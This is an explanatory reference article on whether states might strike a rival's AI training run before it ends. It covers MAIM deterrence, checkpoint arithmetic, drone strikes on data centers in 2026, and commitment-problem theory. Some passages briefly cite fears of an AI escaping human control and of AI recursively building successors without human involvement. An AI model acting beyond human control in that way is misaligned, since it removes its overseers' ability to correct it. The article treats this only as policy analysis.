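# Pressure to strike before a rival's AI training run finishes

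## What are a training run, model weights and the threat to strike them?

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence produce each new model in a training run, a computation that occupies large data centers for weeks or months. Since 2025, writers on security policy have debated whether one state might attack another's data centers to stop such a run, and whether the threat of attack could help keep the peace. A missile or a cyberattack can disable a data center, but the finished model is a computer file, and disabling the data center doesn't eliminate the model once its owner has copied the file elsewhere. A government that feared the model would therefore have a reason to attack before the run ended.

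### How developers make a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a very long sequence of arithmetic whose output depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network is given a stretch of text (usually code and images too) and predicts what comes next. Software compares the prediction with the real continuation, works out how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, and makes the change. After trillions of fragments of text, the weights capture enough of the patterns of language for the network to write an essay or a working program.

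Post-training turns this raw predictor into a usable model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a faulty program. A grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage can add a good deal of ability. A rival would worry about the model that emerges from it, so a strategist has to count both pre-training and post-training as part of the training run.

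Both need compute, which means specialised chips and the data centers that house and power them. Chips working on one model must exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into one site or a few closely linked ones. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. An exposed site is an AI facility that a rival can find and damage, and on this account every frontier developer now has one. That could change with concealed data centers and methods that spread training over many locations, both of which Wildeford and Delaney point to in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

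The weights are tiny by comparison and fit on a few storage drives. Engineers also save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, during training. When they wrote, Wildeford and Delaney thought it very likely that China could steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. But anyone with a stolen or hidden copy would still need compute to run the model, which engineers call inference.

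### Why a state might fear a rival's model

The best-known case for expecting attacks is *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* gives the shortest version of the argument. A state that builds such a system can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and endangers every state, including itself, if it loses control. A rival therefore has grounds to intervene in both cases.

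The fear of domination depends on how fast a lead could grow. The scenario Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next. A country a few months ahead could then extend its lead before others caught up, and develop new weapons faster than anyone could copy them. They suggest it might even find a way around nuclear deterrence.

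A state's promises about how it would use superintelligence would give its rivals only limited reassurance. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the international pressures that ordinarily make states keep their promises would stop working once a state gained a decisive advantage.

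There are serious doubts about all this. As Delaney says, the gap between the two sides is what counts, so a state whose AI stays nearly as good as the leader's has little to fear if the leader crosses some threshold first. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, and expect that theft could keep it close. They also expect enough nuclear forces to survive to retaliate. Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the research institute RAND, goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects the technology to arrive in many small steps and very unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives anyone total dominance. But he grants that perceptions matter at least as much as facts. A government that believed in a sudden leap might act on that belief even if he is right.

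The fear of losing control of AI doesn't depend on who is ahead, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that even allies of the developing state would share it. A government that wants to stop a rival's recursion because nobody could control the result has the same reason to stop its own.

### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues derive Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) from this dilemma. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation deters the bid. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being devastated in return.

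The paper sets out a ladder of responses. The lowest is espionage, to learn what the rival is building. Above that are covert sabotage, meant to degrade a training run without revealing who did it, open cyberattack, and physical attack on data centers, in that order. Delaney's version goes further, to nuclear weapons. Each step does more damage, is harder to deny and is more likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that when two governments have never agreed on what is forbidden, one can use an early, limited act of sabotage to warn the developer that it has crossed a line, leaving room to negotiate before anything worse happens. This works only if there is time to escalate gradually, and a government that discovers the danger a week before a run ends has few options left.

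MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, and readers have often confused the two. It predicts that states will threaten and sabotage each other's most dangerous projects whatever anyone advises, because they have the motive and the means. It recommends that governments make this situation safer by saying what would provoke them (the proposal's main candidate is an intelligence recursion), keeping AI facilities away from cities so that an attack kills fewer people, and opening their projects to some form of inspection.

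Other researchers have identified conditions that MAIM depends on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as one possible international order, a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, and argues that it is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that MAIM assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and that interrupting it would prevent smarter-than-human systems from ever being built. If the detectable signs come only after the dangerous work is complete, MAIM fails even with good spies and accurate missiles.

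### Why a state might leave its sites open to attack

A state that expects sabotage would normally bury its data centers, spread them out or surround them with defences. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to negotiate a promise not to harden or hide AI sites, so that each side can still disable the other's projects. They compare this agreed vulnerability to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles. The reasoning was that a country behind a good shield might think it could strike first and survive the weakened reply, so each side was safer if neither had a shield.

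The main reason for a state to agree to leave its own AI project exposed to sabotage is that, in exchange, it can still stop its rival's. Protecting AI development against every kind of sabotage would also, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, take so much time and effort that a developer who tried it would fall behind. Rivals could also read a rush to move AI work into bunkers as preparation for a bid for dominance, and might attack before the bunkers were finished. In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one defender of MAIM suggested that a state could enforce part of the agreement alone, by threatening to sabotage any large underground data center that a rival began to build.

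AI training sites are exposed to attack today because developers build them huge and visible, which is the cheap and quick way to train a model. Nobody has promised to keep building them this way. An agreement to stay vulnerable would have to last even after hiding became practical and one side had come to think it was winning. Some strategists would rather protect the industry than seek such an agreement. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening the American AI ecosystem, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also look for stability in an AI industry tough enough to absorb an attack.

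### Preventive strikes, pre-emptive strikes and crisis stability

Strategists distinguish pre-emptive strikes from preventive ones. A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that the striker believes is imminent, for example because enemy bombers are on the runway. A preventive strike is meant to stop a future shift in power when no enemy attack is imminent. Governments find it far easier to defend pre-emptive strikes as self-defence, which makes the distinction important politically and legally.

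An attack on a training run is preventive by this test, because the rival is only training a model and may have no plan to attack anyone. Writers on MAIM use both "preventive" and "pre-emptive", sometimes for the same act. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preventive sabotage", while Hendrycks and Khoja write of pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They justify the word by arguing that a state would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to its existence, and that the pursuit of dominance through AI could itself count as an act of war. If other governments accepted that argument, an attack on a data center would look like self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney observe that, for now, most of the world regards training a model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable.

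Two states that might each attack first can frighten one another into doing so. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 10 to each of two states, A and B, and being attacked first is worth 0. Attacking first is worth 6, because it ends the peace but avoids the worst outcome. Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B is about to attack. If A waits, it can expect 10 × (1 − p); if it attacks, it gets 6. Waiting is therefore better only if p is below 40 percent. B is making the same calculation about A, and each knows this, so a rumour that makes A more afraid gives B reason to be more afraid too. The two states may therefore go to war even though both would prefer peace.

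If each state has forces that can survive any attack and hit back just as hard, attacking first is worth no more than being attacked, which is worth 0. Neither state then gains by attacking first, however much it suspects the other, and this condition is called crisis stability.

Jason Ross Arnold describes an AI version of the first situation in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Each side reasons that the other will attack if it believes its opponent is close to superintelligence, that being attacked would mean defeat, and that it should therefore attack first. The second step is doubtful. Wrecking a country's data centers leaves its missiles and hackers intact, so the victim can usually wreck the attacker's data centers in return. But the race could make the first strike decisive. If the attacker finishes its own training run before the victim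 retaliates, the retaliation may come too late to matter.

### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence came to depend on that ability to hit back. Each superpower kept weapons that would survive a surprise attack, so neither could gain from launching one. Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts this logic because it relies for peace on a standing threat to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAD works through retaliation and MAIM through pre-emption, and they see advantages in the difference. The saboteur doesn't need forces that can survive an attack, because it isn't waiting for one. Nobody needs to know who carried out the sabotage either, since a developer can fear losing its project without knowing which rival will be responsible. But the threat is milder. Under MAD, an attacker faces a punishment far worse than anything it could gain, whereas under the basic form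 of MAIM, a developer faces only the failure of its project. According to a RAND critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, a developer might as well carry on, because it loses its program whether it halts voluntarily or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rising pressure and the cost of defences would still slow the developer down and push it towards less dangerous methods.

MAIM and nuclear deterrence both depend on shared beliefs. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper critical of the race, finds MAIM workable only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a missile launch is unmistakable and visible in time to react, while AI progress comes in small steps, none of which is obviously the one to respond to.

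The more important difference is timing. A government that relies on weapons that would survive an attack can wait if it isn't sure what has happened, because its submarines can still fire tomorrow, and the enemy knows it. A government that relies on sabotage has to act before the rival finishes and copies the model, so if it hesitates, it may lose its chance to respond at all. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe rivals who feel drawn to act before it is too late.

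### The closing-window argument

Delaney reduces MAIM to three claims about the United States and China. China will expect near-total disempowerment if America alone develops superintelligence; China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months; and America will back down rather than risk a world war. He gives these probabilities of roughly 70, 60 and 60 percent, each conditional on the ones before, which multiply to about 25 percent. None of the three has a deadline in it. The closing window is the period in which a strike could still prevent a dangerous model from being completed and copied, and an argument for striking within that period needs more premises:

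1. If the rival completes the model, it will gain the power to dominate other states, or it will lose control of the model with catastrophic results.
2. The threatened state can recognise, while the run is still under way, that the run is likely to produce such a model.
3. A strike before the run ends would prevent the model or delay it long enough to matter.
4. Once the rival has completed the model and copied its weights, no acceptable strike would remove the danger.
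5. No other course, such as negotiation, better defences or a comparable model of the state's own, would protect the state well enough.
6. The expected harm from striking, including retaliation and a wider war, is smaller than the expected harm from letting the rival finish.

Therefore the threatened state must strike before training ends or not at all.

Premises 3 and 4 together create the deadline. The state could wait for better information if a late strike worked nearly as well as an early one, and it would have no reason to hurry if an early strike achieved little. The other four premises concern whether it should strike at all, so a government could accept the deadline and still decide not to strike.

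## What does destroying a data center undo before, during and after training?

The effect of a strike depends on when it comes. An attacker can destroy a rival's chips at any time, but it can destroy the weights only before someone copies them elsewhere.

Before a training run begins, there are no weights to destroy. An attack destroys buildings, chips and electrical equipment, and delays the run until the developer finds other compute. In October 2026, for example, Ukrainian drones hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, as Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Martin says data centers are hard to replace because they take so much money and labour to build.

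The largest AI sites would be harder still to replace. Project Rainier, an Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors on an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* estimates that each gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion, which would put a site of that size at about $38 billion. Even after losing such a site, the developer's staff would still know how to train the model and could start wherever they found enough chips.

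### Copies and checkpoints

A model with 1 trillion weights, or parameters, takes up 2 terabytes (2 trillion bytes) when each weight is stored in 2 bytes, a common format. RAND (2024), a report on protecting weights from theft, also put frontier models in the terabytes. At 8 bits per byte, the file is 16 trillion bits, which a link carrying 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second can send in just under 27 minutes. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer takes about four and a half hours.

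RAND expects the size of frontier models to help defend them against theft, because a large unauthorised transfer is easier to notice or block. The owner can still copy the weights freely, since it controls the network. If it wanted a copy at a second site, that copy would already be there by the time a government learned, an hour late, that the run had ended. Destroying the data center would then not destroy the weights.

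The same arithmetic applies to unfinished models. Chips and cables fail often in a run that uses thousands of them, so engineers save checkpoints as they go and resume from the latest one after a failure. A checkpoint is larger than the finished weights because it also includes the running averages that the training software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. In a common set-up, a checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per weight, or about 12 terabytes for the trillion-weight model. Sending that over the 10-gigabit link takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, so a developer could easily send out a checkpoint every day.

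A developer may not keep copies of its checkpoints outside the data center. If its only worry is a broken chip, it can store them in the same building, but an attack that burns the building down would destroy them too. Copies elsewhere would survive, though they also give thieves another place to steal from. A developer that expects an attack will probably accept that risk.

### The delay from a strike during training

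Suppose a strike comes after E days of training, with R days left. Let s be the share of the run's compute that survives and can continue the run. If s is one-third, the developer now completes a third as much training per day as before.

With an up-to-date checkpoint stored elsewhere, the developer keeps the first E days of work. The rest now takes R/s days instead of R, so:

delay = R/s − R = R(1/s − 1)

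With no copy elsewhere, the developer must repeat the whole run at the slower pace. That takes (E + R)/s days from the strike, when only R days had remained:

delay = (E + R)/s − R

For a 90-day run with s = 1/3, the two formulas give these delays:

| Day of the strike | Delay with checkpoints elsewhere | Delay with no copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 days | 180 days |
| 30 | 120 days | 210 days |
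| 60 | 60 days | 240 days |
| 85 | 10 days | 265 days |
| 89 | 2 days | 269 days |

At the start of training, a strike causes the same delay whether or not checkpoints leave the site, because there is no work to lose. If checkpoints leave the site, each day the attacker waits shortens the delay by two days, so the window closes gradually, and by the last week a strike achieves almost nothing. If they stay on site, each day of waiting lengthens the delay by a day, because there is one more day of work to destroy. The window then closes abruptly when the developer sends the finished weights to another site. A strike on day 89 would set the developer back by about nine months, but one on day 91, after the transfer, would leave it with its model.

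A government that wrongly believes the checkpoints are still in the building may think it can safely wait until the final days, and then find that its strike gains it only a week or two. The rival would also have the day-85 checkpoint, a working model that may be nearly as capable as the finished one.

Many developers would fall between the two cases, sending copies out from time to time. If c is the number of days of work done since the last outside copy, the delay is (R + c)/s − R. A developer that sends out a copy weekly could lose up to seven days of work, so a strike on day 85 could delay it by up to 31 days. With daily copies, the delay would be at most 13 days. Sending out copies weekly or daily therefore provides most of the protection.

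The formula also gives the size of attack needed for a given delay. Delaney's version of the MAIM argument supposes that China could delay American AI by at least six months. To cause a 180-day delay when checkpoints are stored elsewhere, the attacker must reduce s to R/(R + 180). In the 90-day run, that means destroying two-thirds of the developer's usable compute on day 0, six-sevenths on day 60, and about 97 percent on day 85. A government that waited until most of the run was over would need a much bigger attack for the same delay, and a bigger attack is more likely to start a war.

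The formulas assume that training slows in exact proportion to the compute lost, that engineers can switch the run over immediately, and that the attacker strikes only once. Relaxing any of these assumptions makes the delay longer. For example, the surviving chips may be in different places with poor connections between them, which would slow training further. A government could shorten the delay by ordering other companies to lend their chips or by buying time on an ally's chips, which would raise s.

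The value of s also depends on how a developer divides its compute between training and inference. Suppose a developer has 40 percent of its chips at a training site and uses the other 60 percent elsewhere to answer customers' questions. If it lost the training site, it could move the run to the other chips and have more compute for it than before. If it had saved checkpoints outside the training site, the delay might be little more than the time needed to switch over, though customers would lose their service. The switch would rarely be this easy, because chips bought for inference may lack the fast links that a large training run needs.

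Still, some companies already move machines between the two jobs. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) quotes an interview in which Valery Stromov, an executive at the Russian internet company Yandex, described its system. Some of the servers that answer queries by day are automatically switched to training models when traffic falls in the evening.

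### When no compute survives

If s = 0, the formulas fail because they divide by zero. The developer has to wait for replacement compute. If that takes B days and the new chips are as fast as the old ones, the delay is B days with an outside checkpoint and B + E days without one.

Suppose B, the time needed to rebuild, is a year. If the developer has checkpoints stored outside the data center, a strike on day 10 and a strike on day 85 both delay it by 365 days. Without them, the delays are 375 and 450 days. Nearly all of the delay is now rebuilding time, so an attacker confident of destroying everything loses little by waiting, as long as it acts before the run ends. It would need to be very confident, because if even a tenth of the compute survived a strike on day 85, a developer with outside checkpoints could finish the last five days of work in 50 days.

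Rebuilding also limits the delay when some compute survives, because the developer trains slowly for B days and then returns to full speed. If the run is still unfinished when the new chips arrive, the delay is B(1 − s) with outside checkpoints and E days longer without them. If replacement takes 180 days and s is again one-third, the day-85 strike with no copies elsewhere causes a delay of 205 days instead of the 265 given by the simple formula. Strikes in the first month delay the run by at most 120 days if the checkpoints are elsewhere. A rich developer with chips on order is therefore harder to delay than the table suggests, and one that cannot replace its chips is easier to delay.

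### What a strike can still achieve after training ends

An attack that comes too late to destroy the weights may still be useful, because the developer needs chips to run the model. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a nation's power will depend on how many AI chips its systems can run on, as well as on how capable those systems are.

Figures for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, show how much the number of copies matters. RAND estimated that running it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three-quarters of a word. One copy producing 50 tokens a second all year would produce nearly 1.6 billion tokens and cost less than $8,000. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, so running ten thousand such copies for a year would cost about as much as the training did, and running a million would cost up to a hundred times as much. Prices have changed, and newer models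 often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so these ratios no longer hold exactly. Even so, a developer that lost nearly all its compute could probably still run some copies of its model, though not a million.

The value of a late strike depends on what makes the model dangerous. If the attacker fears that millions of copies will do the work of engineers, destroying two-thirds of the rival's compute would remove roughly two-thirds of that labor and set the rival back considerably. If it instead fears that the model will produce one decisive design, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a country's infrastructure, a handful of copies might be enough. A strike would then have to eliminate almost every chip on which the rival could run the model, including chips it rents abroad.

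A late strike would also delay the next model. Training a successor takes compute, usually more than the last model took, and an intelligence recursion would require training many successors in turn. If the first model isn't yet decisive, a government that failed to stop it still has time to interfere with the second. But the rival would be better placed by then, because it could use the first model to improve its defences and find more efficient ways of training.

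A late strike achieves much less if other people have the weights, because destroying the developer's data centers doesn't stop them from running the model. Thieves may have copied the weights, or the developer may have published them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Someone who has the weights needs only enough compute for inference and a description of the model's architecture (how its calculations are arranged), which they may be able to work out from the weights.

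Destroying a data center also leaves the developer's methods intact. An engineer can carry a model's architecture out in their head, as RAND points out, and many people at the company need to know it. If a developer somehow lost every copy of its weights, its staff would still know which ideas had worked. It would have to pay for the training run again, but it could skip much of the earlier research.

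It is therefore probably true that no acceptable strike would remove the danger once the rival has completed and copied the model (premise 4 of the closing-window argument). But a strike may still reduce the danger for a time. The government would then have a worse option after the run ends than before it, which is a weaker conclusion than that it must strike before training ends or not at all. How much worse depends mostly on how many copies the rival needs to run, which nobody can know before the model exists.

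### What the attacks of 2026 disrupted

Drones hit large data centers in two campaigns in 2026. The attacks are evidence of how well copies survive and how long replacement takes, though neither campaign hit a frontier AI site or was an attempt to stop a superintelligence.

On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) quotes AWS advising customers to move their work to other regions at once. AWS groups its data centers into "availability zones" so that if one fails, the others can keep working. In Bahrain, however, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left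 customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In September AWS admitted that it could not recover anything held only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the Emirates.

Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that most customers had moved by then. Those with usable copies in other regions could carry on, but data stored only at the damaged sites was lost. The same would be true of an AI developer's checkpoints. A copy in a neighbouring building, or even in another zone of the same region, may not survive if the attacker keeps striking.

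The Gulf attacks also give some idea of B, the rebuilding time. More than six months afterwards, damaged facilities in both countries were still mostly offline, according to the Hindustan Times, and AWS had promised only a further update on Bahrain in early 2027. But there is good reason not to hurry to rebuild sites within range of an enemy that might attack again. A government that badly wanted a model finished would spend more and look for chips in safer places. The same article says the facilities were cloud-computing sites, far smaller than AI data centers usually are. AWS announced losses of customers' data and services but did not mention a training run.

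Ukraine's October strikes came closer to the case that worries strategists, because Yandex, one of the targets, trains its own AI models. Drones hit its data center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on 8 October, its Kaluga site on 9 October and its Vladimir site on 11 October. Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers and Vladimir the third. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* counts about five data centers hit across Russia that month, belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and the internet company VK. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the strikes as apparently aimed at Russia's AI plans. In *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026), however, President Zelensky calls the Kaluga strike part of a tit-for-tat response to Russian strikes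 on Ukrainian data centers.

Early reports suggested severe damage to Russian AI. On the day of the first strike, Yandex could not say whether it could restore the equipment at Sasovo, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* said the supercomputers had probably not survived, given the size of the fire. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) cited an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, which claimed that all three machines were out of action indefinitely, that cleaning the servers could take up to six months, and that replacing damaged chips would take years because of sanctions.

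Then, on 26 October, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it was setting them up at new sites, where they would go back to training language models, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has customers and shareholders to reassure, so its claim isn't conclusive. If it is true, though, the attacks took the buildings out of use but left the most valuable chips intact. Operators can sometimes move machines out of a damaged data center, so counting burnt-out buildings may badly overstate how much compute an attack has destroyed.

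Yandex didn't mention a training run in its short statement on the attacks. It had used the two machines at Sasovo for its language model, YandexGPT, and they were still offline 18 days after the first strike, so any run on them in early October must have stopped or moved to other machines. How much this set the company back depends on where it kept its checkpoints and how many other servers it could use for training. CNews notes that Yandex gave no date for switching the supercomputers back on. By November, The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) was describing the strikes as an added burden on an industry already short of chips and electricity, which is much milder than a setback of years.

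The effect on inference is better documented. The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia* reports that the strike at Vladimir disrupted more than 80 services, including the interface through which other companies' software uses YandexGPT. Presumably the weights were safe, but customers still could not rely on the model, which is a small example of what a strike after training can do.

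Yandex's cloud customers had a similar experience to Amazon's. By November the company had restored more than 97 percent of their data and given up on the remaining 2.84 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The company said that customers who used its backup tools had lost nothing. But a backup can be safe and still be inaccessible for a while. Just after the second strike, the founder of a dating app with 8,000 users told Reuters that he could not get at his backup because it was in the same cloud. An AI developer in his position could not resume training from an intact checkpoint until access returned.

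Yandex moved a few thousand chips to another building within weeks, but that hardly shows that anyone could do the same with several hundred thousand, which would need a new site with hundreds of megawatts of power already available. The two supercomputers at Sasovo had 2,688 chips between them, according to Mynavi News' *ロシア大手ITサービス「Yandex」のデータセンター2拠点がドローン攻撃で損傷* (2026), and the chips were of a type that Yandex was already using in 2021. Project Rainier has computing power equivalent to about 175 times as many chips of a faster type.

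Spare capacity matters more at that scale. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data center belonging to the web host MiroHost in September, only about one customer in 20 suffered, because the company had already reserved enough computing power in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. In the formulas, this reserve gave MiroHost a value of s close to 1. Yandex could also shift some of its work to other sites. But Vladimir was attacked two days after Kaluga, and after the second strike an analyst at the Russian broker T-Investments warned that Yandex would lose this option if the attacks continued.

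## When does waiting cost more than striking?

A strike on a data center hurts both sides. The developer loses expensive machines, and the attacker risks retaliation and a wider war. Both governments should therefore prefer an agreement, such as one that lets the developer finish its AI model in return for a promise never to use it to dominate anyone. According to the theory of preventive war, they might fight anyway because the threatened government couldn't rely on that promise.

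### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war harms both sides, there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may agree about all the facts but be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, because no authority above them can enforce it. Fearon calls the second a commitment problem, and it can lead to preventive war when one state is growing stronger.

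Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states divide a prize worth 1 a year. A war would give the winner the whole prize permanently but destroy a fifth of its value. Today each state has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year from fighting. Splitting the prize equally forever would give each 0.5 a year, so both prefer the split.

But next year the rising state's chance of winning will be 90 percent. It could then expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year from a war, so it will accept no less in peace, leaving the declining state at most 0.28. Even if the rising state gave up the whole prize this year, the declining state would get 1 now and 0.28 a year afterwards. Fighting today gives the declining state 0.4 a year, which adds up to more over any period longer than six years. The equal split would still be better for both, but the rising state cannot commit to it.

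Under the general condition in Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), states fight if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what they would save by keeping the peace. Let x be the rise in one side's chance of winning, and d the share of the prize that war destroys. States that care enough about the future will fight if x(1 − d) > d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, x has to exceed 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, x would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

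A slow rise gives the rising state more time to compensate the declining one. If the rise to 90 percent took ten years, and the rising state gave up the whole prize throughout, the declining state would have to look more than 60 years ahead for fighting now to be the better choice. It therefore matters a lot whether Mazarr is right that AI will advance in many small steps. Rivals can adjust to gradual gains, but they would have almost no time to adjust if a single finished model transformed the balance of power.

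In this theory, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack. Fearon's example is 1914, when Germany's leaders worried about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans without attacking Germany or Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He claims that this reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

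Fearon also points out that the declining state can't commit itself either. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, it would keep its bargaining power and wouldn't need to attack now. Nuclear weapons might make that commitment believable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence wouldn't give its developer a decisive advantage if rivals could still deter it. But they argue that anyone who expects a decisive advantage must also expect rivals to consider attacking before the system is complete. A rival might gamble that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war, and prefer that risk to permanent insecurity.

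### Promises about a finished AI model

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the clearest application of this theory to AI. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling" them. In the paper's game, the developer first makes a promise or gives something up to signal good intentions. Its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the developer gets a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. The rival doesn't know whether the developer wants to trample it, but knows that being trampled would be worse than a war.

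Suppose the rival thinks trampling would be five times as bad as a war. If the signal is uninformative, the rival should attack once it puts the chance of trampling above one in five.

A rival can't learn a developer's intentions from most signals. If a promise would keep the rival from attacking, an aggressive developer would make it too, wait until its AI was ready, and then break it. Spending money to prove good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive developer would spend the same amount for the chance to dominate. A promise works in the basic game only if the developer would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary penalties, such as a damaged reputation, are large enough. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

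The people in charge may also change. A president who sincerely promised restraint could leave office before the model was finished, or find the temptation harder to resist once domination was within reach. Fearon's version of the problem arises even though his states never change their aims, so the possibility of such changes makes promises about AI even harder to believe.

Patell and Guest think doubt makes the problem more manageable. A rival may be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to dominate others. The rival might also expect to catch up later. Modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack. But their game gives the rival only one chance to attack and no way to resolve these doubts first, whereas a government watching a real training run could wait and learn more.

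### Striking now or waiting to find out

The following two-period model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. A government can strike a rival's training run now, or wait one period, learn whether the run is dangerous, and then decide. It needs five quantities:

- q is the probability that the run is dangerous.
- L is the loss the government will suffer if the run is dangerous and nobody stops it. A harmless run causes no loss.
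- r is the share of L that a strike averts.
- C is the cost of striking, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war.
- h is the chance that the window closes while the government waits to learn the truth.

If the government strikes now, it pays C in any case. It also suffers the part of the loss that a strike can't avert, if the run was dangerous:

expected loss from striking now = C + q(1 − r)L

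If it waits and the run proves harmless, it loses nothing. If the run proves dangerous, there are two possibilities. With probability h the window has closed and the government loses L. Otherwise it strikes, which costs C and leaves a loss of (1 − r)L. So:

expected loss from waiting = q[hL + (1 − h)(C + (1 − r)L)]

This assumes that rL is greater than C, so that a strike on a run known to be dangerous is worth its cost. Striking now is better when the first expression is smaller than the second, which simplifies to:

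C(1 − q) < hq(rL − C)

The left side is the cost of attacking a harmless run, multiplied by the chance of doing so. The right side is the net benefit of a strike on a dangerous run, multiplied by the chance that the government waits too long to get it. Dividing gives the rule. Strike now if:

h > C(1 − q) / [q(rL − C)]

If L = 100, r = 0.6, C = 20 and the run has an even chance of being dangerous, the expected loss is 40 from striking now and 50 from never striking. Waiting would have an expected loss of only 30 if there were no risk of the window closing, because the government would never attack a harmless run. Each 10-percentage-point increase in h, the chance that the window closes, adds 2 to that loss, so waiting becomes worse than striking now once h passes 0.5.

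At q = 0.8 the threshold falls to 0.125, so a government that is fairly sure of the danger should strike now if the chance of missing the window is more than one in eight. The threshold is lower because the government has less to learn by waiting and more to lose if it misses the window.

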